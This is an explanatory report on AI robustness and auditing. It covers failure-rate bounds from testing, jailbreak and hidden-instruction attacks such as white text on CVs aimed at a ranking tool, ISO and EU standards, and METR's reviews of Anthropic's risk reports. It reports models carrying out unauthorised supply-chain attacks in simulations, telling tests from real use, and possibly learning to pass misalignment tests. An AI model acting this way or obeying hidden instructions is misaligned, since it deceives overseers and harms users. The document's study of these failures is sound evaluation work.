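The OECD's robustness principle mentions all three abilities in one sentence. NIST's voluntary framework distinguishes them more clearly. It lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and includes robustness in the first.

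The rules for the most capable general-purpose models concentrate on attacks. The Code of Practice requires developers to have safeguards that hold up in simulated attacks and to protect the model itself from theft, whereas Article 15 covers how a finished system behaves when someone interferes with it. For the ranking tool, the model's developer would have to guard against theft of the language model inside it, and the software firm would have to deal with hidden white text.

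Company safety frameworks also focus on how well safeguards resist attack, because a filter against weapons advice is of little use if people can easily get round it. Their capability thresholds don't specify what share of attacks the safeguards must stop.

| Instrument | Reliability | Stability | Resistance to attack | Level to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, as accuracy and consistency | Yes, as robustness | Yes, as cybersecurity | "Appropriate" |
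| Code of Practice | Only where failures could cause severe harm | Only where failures could cause severe harm | Yes, including theft of the model | Developer proposes, AI Office can question |
| OECD principle | Yes, in normal use | Yes, in adverse conditions | Yes, as misuse and security | None |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Organisation chooses |
| Company safety frameworks | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, including theft of the model | Company decides |

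China's security standard, with its minimum refusal rate of 95%, is a rare exception to this lack of numbers.

### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose the software firm tests its tool on 300 scanned CVs and it reads every one correctly. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the firm may have been lucky. If the tool fails on a share p of all scans, the chance of getting n correct results in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

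(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a tool completes 300 trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A tool that failed 1% of the time would fail 10,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, a firm would need about three million clean trials.

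Testing alone therefore can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this with the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Aircraft makers also rely on knowing how each part can fail and on building in backups. AI developers can add backups, but they can't yet trace in the same detail how a large language model reaches its answers.

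The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the firm chose the scans at random from the kind the tool will receive. Running ten CVs through the tool 30 times each would produce 300 results but give little evidence of how it would handle other CVs.

### Attackers don't choose at random

The 3/n bound applies to failures on random inputs, but an attacker looks for the inputs that make a system fail. Suppose one in every 10,000 possible hidden messages would make the ranking tool put an applicant first. A test of 300 random messages would have about a 97% chance of missing every message that works. An applicant who found one could use it for every job and share it with friends, and the tool would fail nearly every time they applied.

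An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that measures only how often single attempts succeed can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for both single and repeated attempts at attacks that hide instructions in outside material, for example as white text on a CV. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of single attacks. The security company Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

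The two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks were different. But even Astra's 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's tests would mean about a 3% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the 8.5% doesn't show how well attacks designed specifically for Astra would work.

The bound also fails when real use differs from the test. The firm's 300 scans might all come from a good office scanner, while the supermarket's applicants send phone photographs. A more serious example is Astra, which never cheated in OpenAI's test with very hard hacking tasks. OpenAI warned that this "does not establish" that it would respect every limit in the real world. On 28 September the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised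 attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the situations differed. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

### Current models can do easy tasks, but not every time

The best recent evidence on reliability comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks formed 136 groups of four close variants. Each model tried every task six times without tools, and the researchers used the results to estimate how the model would do on 16 tries at a group, four for each variant.

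| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

A buyer who saw only the middle column would think these models almost equally good. The top five of the 18 models averaged 85.8% for getting all 16 tries right. Small differences on a single try grow quickly over 16 tries, since one mistake fails the whole group. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

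About half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from tasks it got right only sometimes. The software firm therefore needs to test many different CVs and run each one several times.

It should test scans especially carefully. Mistakes in interpreting images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the models were relatively weak at reading text in images. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

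These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, though 16 of the 18 models in the results came out later. Requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 is also a harsh standard. People answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly on one try, but the researchers didn't test them on the variants. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only about one time in five.

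Reliability can improve quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 right for 49.7% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so for 73.7%. Over a longer period, though, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability, while accuracy rose much faster. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of two sets of practical tasks, such as handling customers' airline bookings.

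The same experiment tested stability. Most models still performed well when a tool failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The experiment did not include deliberate attacks, and the models tested are older than the best ones in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Safeguards have improved, but unevenly

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its developer has told it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests.

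Ways past the safeguards were becoming much harder to find in some systems. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later model's. A novice would probably need far longer.

Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to get models to help with other kinds of harm. Safeguards on models with downloadable weights were also easier to defeat, because users can remove them. More capable models were not reliably safer, since general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences.

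Later tests had similar results. In February 2026 AISI reported an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. In October it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable biology models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compared four leading models in July 2026 by estimating what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. Like the bound from 300 clean trials, that figure reflects how hard the testers looked as well as how strong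 the safeguards are. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it expects skilled attackers to do better. The developers have since released newer models.

### Should the law set a number?

Legislators could write a minimum level of robustness into the law, require companies to follow a process, or leave the level to technical standards.

A numerical requirement is the easiest kind to enforce, because an inspector can compare a test result with it and a company can't choose a low target for itself. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an AI agent from a trial to real work, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. They also warn that developers could improve their scores without fixing the causes of failure.

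Requiring a fixed percentage works badly against attackers because they can try repeatedly. If a model had an independent 95% chance of refusing each harmful request, someone who tried 15 times would have a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once. One figure also could not suit all high-risk systems, since a misread exam paper does less harm than a lift door that closes on a passenger.

A required process can deal with problems that the designers of a fixed test didn't foresee. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 15 into a list of checks, such as whether the provider has tested the system on extreme cases, monitors the system's input data for changes, and has deliberately caused faults to see whether the system recovers. Monitoring can continue for as long as the system is in use. But a provider could complete every check and still sell a tool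 that misreads one scan in ten.

Standards can set different levels for different uses, as *Lost in Vagueness* recommends, and experts can usually revise them faster than legislators can amend a law. The main objection is that legislators would be letting a technical committee decide how many applicants a tool may misjudge, which is partly a political question.

The best choice depends on the ability. For reliability and stability, standards could set a maximum failure rate for each use, and the law could require companies to publish how many trials they ran, how they chose them and the upper bound on the failure rate. For example, a standard for recruitment tools might require an upper bound of 1% on scanned CVs. A firm could meet this by testing 300 randomly chosen scans with no failures. An upper bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 scans, which even a small firm could probably manage.

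Making a system resistant to attack requires continued testing by outsiders, with a stated amount of time or money, and a duty to fix the flaws they find. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that lists attacks every frontier model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against. Failing would show that a model's developer had fallen behind the state of the art, though a model that passed might still be insecure. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could help regulators decide which need urgent action. The firm that sells the ranking tool would have to keep testing it against new hidden messages for as long as supermarkets used it, because applicants would keep inventing them.

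## What can standards, certificates and audits prove?

A supermarket that buys the applicant-ranking tool can't repeat all the software firm's tests, but it can ask whether the firm follows a recognised standard, has a certificate, or has had the tool audited by an outsider. In an audit, someone other than the responsible team examines something against stated criteria and reports the findings. The supermarket needs to know what the outsider examined, because a firm can get a certificate for its management without anyone checking the tool's rankings.

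### NIST's four functions

NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, name the people responsible and train them.
- Map: describe what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most, deal with them and keep monitoring.

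The software firm might start by giving one manager the power to stop a release. It would then record that some of its customers have mostly promoted men, calculate the tool's impact ratio and the share of scans it misreads, and decide whether to retrain the tool or withdraw it. NIST splits the four functions into 72 more detailed outcomes but deliberately doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A firm could therefore find an impact ratio of 0.50, document it, accept it and still follow the framework.

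NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary for private companies. NIST doesn't certify compliance, so a company's claim to follow the framework is self-reported. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would affect one of the framework's 19 categories, which covers the diversity of the teams that manage AI risks. NIST could remove these references and still keep its separate call to evaluate fairness and bias.

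Some state laws give the framework legal effect. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, offered a comparable defence. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they use national and international standards, but does not require them to adopt any particular one.

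### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 describes an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers, then assesses the risks and the possible effects on people. It chooses controls using the standard's list of 38 as a reference, and justifies any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

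An organisation that wants a certificate pays an outside certifier, which first reads the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

The certifier would check that the software firm has a procedure for assessing harm to applicants, evidence that someone has used it, and a record of what managers did about the results. It wouldn't test the tool by ranking a set of CVs and comparing the results for men and women. The certificate would show that the firm runs a management process, but the tool could still be unfair or unreliable. The supermarket should also read the statement of scope, since a company can certify one department and leave out another.

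Schellman, a US assessment firm, certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. The certificate did not guarantee how Anthropic's models would behave, so the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic later reported don't mean that Schellman made a mistake.

A management process is still worth having. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, and most of the company safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got no marks on that criterion. The standard also gives staff a written procedure to point to when a manager wants to skip a test.

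### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act gives standards a bigger role. Its rules for high-risk systems use terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative", which harmonised standards are supposed to turn into testable criteria. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply, so an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong with the system.

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act. After they missed the April 2025 deadline, the Commission gave them until August, which they also missed. By late October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

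The new standard will help the software firm write procedures and assign responsibilities, but it won't specify how many women the training data should include or how many scans the tool may misread. The firm can't use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, because only harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications create the presumption of conformity. The ISO standard lets an organisation manage risk in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

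The delay is more expensive for providers of some biometric systems, because they can assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise, they must pay a notified body to do the assessment.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which it considers comparable to standards as a practical tool, but following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

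### Should engineers decide what is fair?

In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft AI Act would leave much of the real rule-making to private standards bodies. Those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations in which national standards organisations vote. Most of the experts who draft the standards do so on an employer's time, which favours companies that can spare staff. European consumer groups and trade unions can comment but can't vote.

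If a committee wrote a standard requiring recruitment tools to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8, it would rule out the version of the ranking tool that selects 40 men and 20 women and allow the one that selects 30 of each. The committee would be making a decision about equality between men and women, but voters could not remove its members.

The usual reply is that legislators have kept the final say. Companies don't have to use the standards, and the Commission assesses each one before citing it in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can write its own specifications if a standard doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice also made the process more open in 2024, when it ruled in a case about toy safety that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which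 standards bodies normally sell.

These safeguards protect large companies better than small ones. A large provider can pay lawyers and statisticians to defend its own method. The software firm can't afford to do that, so it will probably follow the voluntary standard much as if it were law.

Engineers are well placed to specify how to calculate an impact ratio, how many applicants to include and how to report the uncertainty. Elected legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, should decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. The objection to engineers setting acceptable limits is weaker for misread scans, since hardly anyone wants more of them, but someone still has to weigh accuracy against cost.

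### What makes an audit informative

An audit can examine the tool itself, which a management certificate doesn't. How much a reader can learn from it depends on five conditions:

- Independence: the auditor has nothing to gain from a favourable result. If the software firm chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.
- Access: the auditor can see enough to find a problem. A sales demonstration isn't enough to discover how the tool treats rejected applicants.
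- Criteria: the auditor knows what would count as a failure.
- Competence: the auditor understands both the technology and the way people use it.
- Freedom to publish: the auditor can report bad results without the firm's permission.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says an audit can mislead if, for example, the audit firm assesses controls it helped design, or agrees to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. A useful report therefore explains what the auditor left out.

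Criteria are the hardest condition to meet for frontier models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on misalignment tests, but training may only have taught the model to do well on them.

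A bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 produces a precise measure but reveals little about whether the tool picked suitable people.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including the one from August 2026. The misalignment case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, one of the models being assessed.

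Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but taking that long to find it is a good argument for having outsiders check the safeguards too.

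METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

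They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and were less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

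The reasons for a rating matter more than the rating itself. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason weakens as its successors become more capable. A customer using a Claude model released since July therefore can't assume that METR's conclusion applies to it.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI could automate research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had surveyed only a small sample of staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". If 20 randomly chosen employees all answered "no", up to about 14% of all staff might still have answered "yes", by the same calculation used for the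 300 clean scans.

Anthropic has since given METR better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six people, whose access to internal tools nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of the team's risk analysis.

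On 5 November METR published two documents from a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. With better access, METR had found a more specific reason for concern.

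The public saw much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

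| Condition | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Some METR staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees | The same |
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Criteria | Anthropic's own argument about risk | Anthropic's own argument and warning threshold |
| Competence | Specialists in evaluating frontier models | The same |
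| Freedom to publish | Anthropic could veto or redact but did neither | Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic allowed the October review to appear without redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's feedback. But a veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers never see blocked reviews, and the published ones may look better than the full set. Anthropic had another kind of control in September, when METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and could edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text.

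In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks the necessary independence, staff and authority. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure about its staff's social ties and the research centre it shares with some AI company employees, and adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

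METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that those ties haven't silenced it. The objections about staff and authority are harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators can't replace a regulator, but they can tell the public far more than it would otherwise know.

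### The OpenAI dismissals

Even an auditor with full access to a company's computers needs employees willing to explain what the files mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but hasn't said what information they mishandled. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), early reports suggested that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

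Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

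Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information the company has good reason to protect, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure which answers to an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. California's SB 53 offers limited help because its whistleblower rules don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. A company that invites evaluators in could reduce the problem by putting in writing what staff may tell them and promising not to punish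 anyone who follows those rules.

### Who may audit under the White House accord?

The September accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but sets no qualifications for the role. Desai calls this a critical gap, since two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods, and independent checks on auditors' work. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also calls for rules. According to the article's summary, a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

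Both executives have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI assessments. Strict qualifications could send more work to established firms and shut out non-profits such as METR, which know the models well but aren't accredited as auditors. But the gap is real, since the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is competent to judge a frontier model.

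Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are automatically qualified for the whole job. Evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, while assurance firms have more experience of checking evidence and controls and of handling conflicts of interest. The US accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC have tried to combine these skills by pairing an established kind of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

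Anthropic is working with METR, the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture announced a partnership in late 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has some interest in Claude's reputation, though Anthropic accounts for only a small part of its business. Schellman has already certified Anthropic, so it would also have a conflict to disclose if it audited the company.

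Qualification requirements won't be enough to produce good audits if they make audits too expensive for smaller developers. Desai suggests matching the requirements to the risk, so a ranking tool could have a much simpler audit than a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser.

Legislators have started to fill the gap. Illinois already has rules for its auditors, but its audits don't begin until 2028, and the companies that signed the accord have to hire their auditors this month. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must strengthen its system for evaluating frontier AI.
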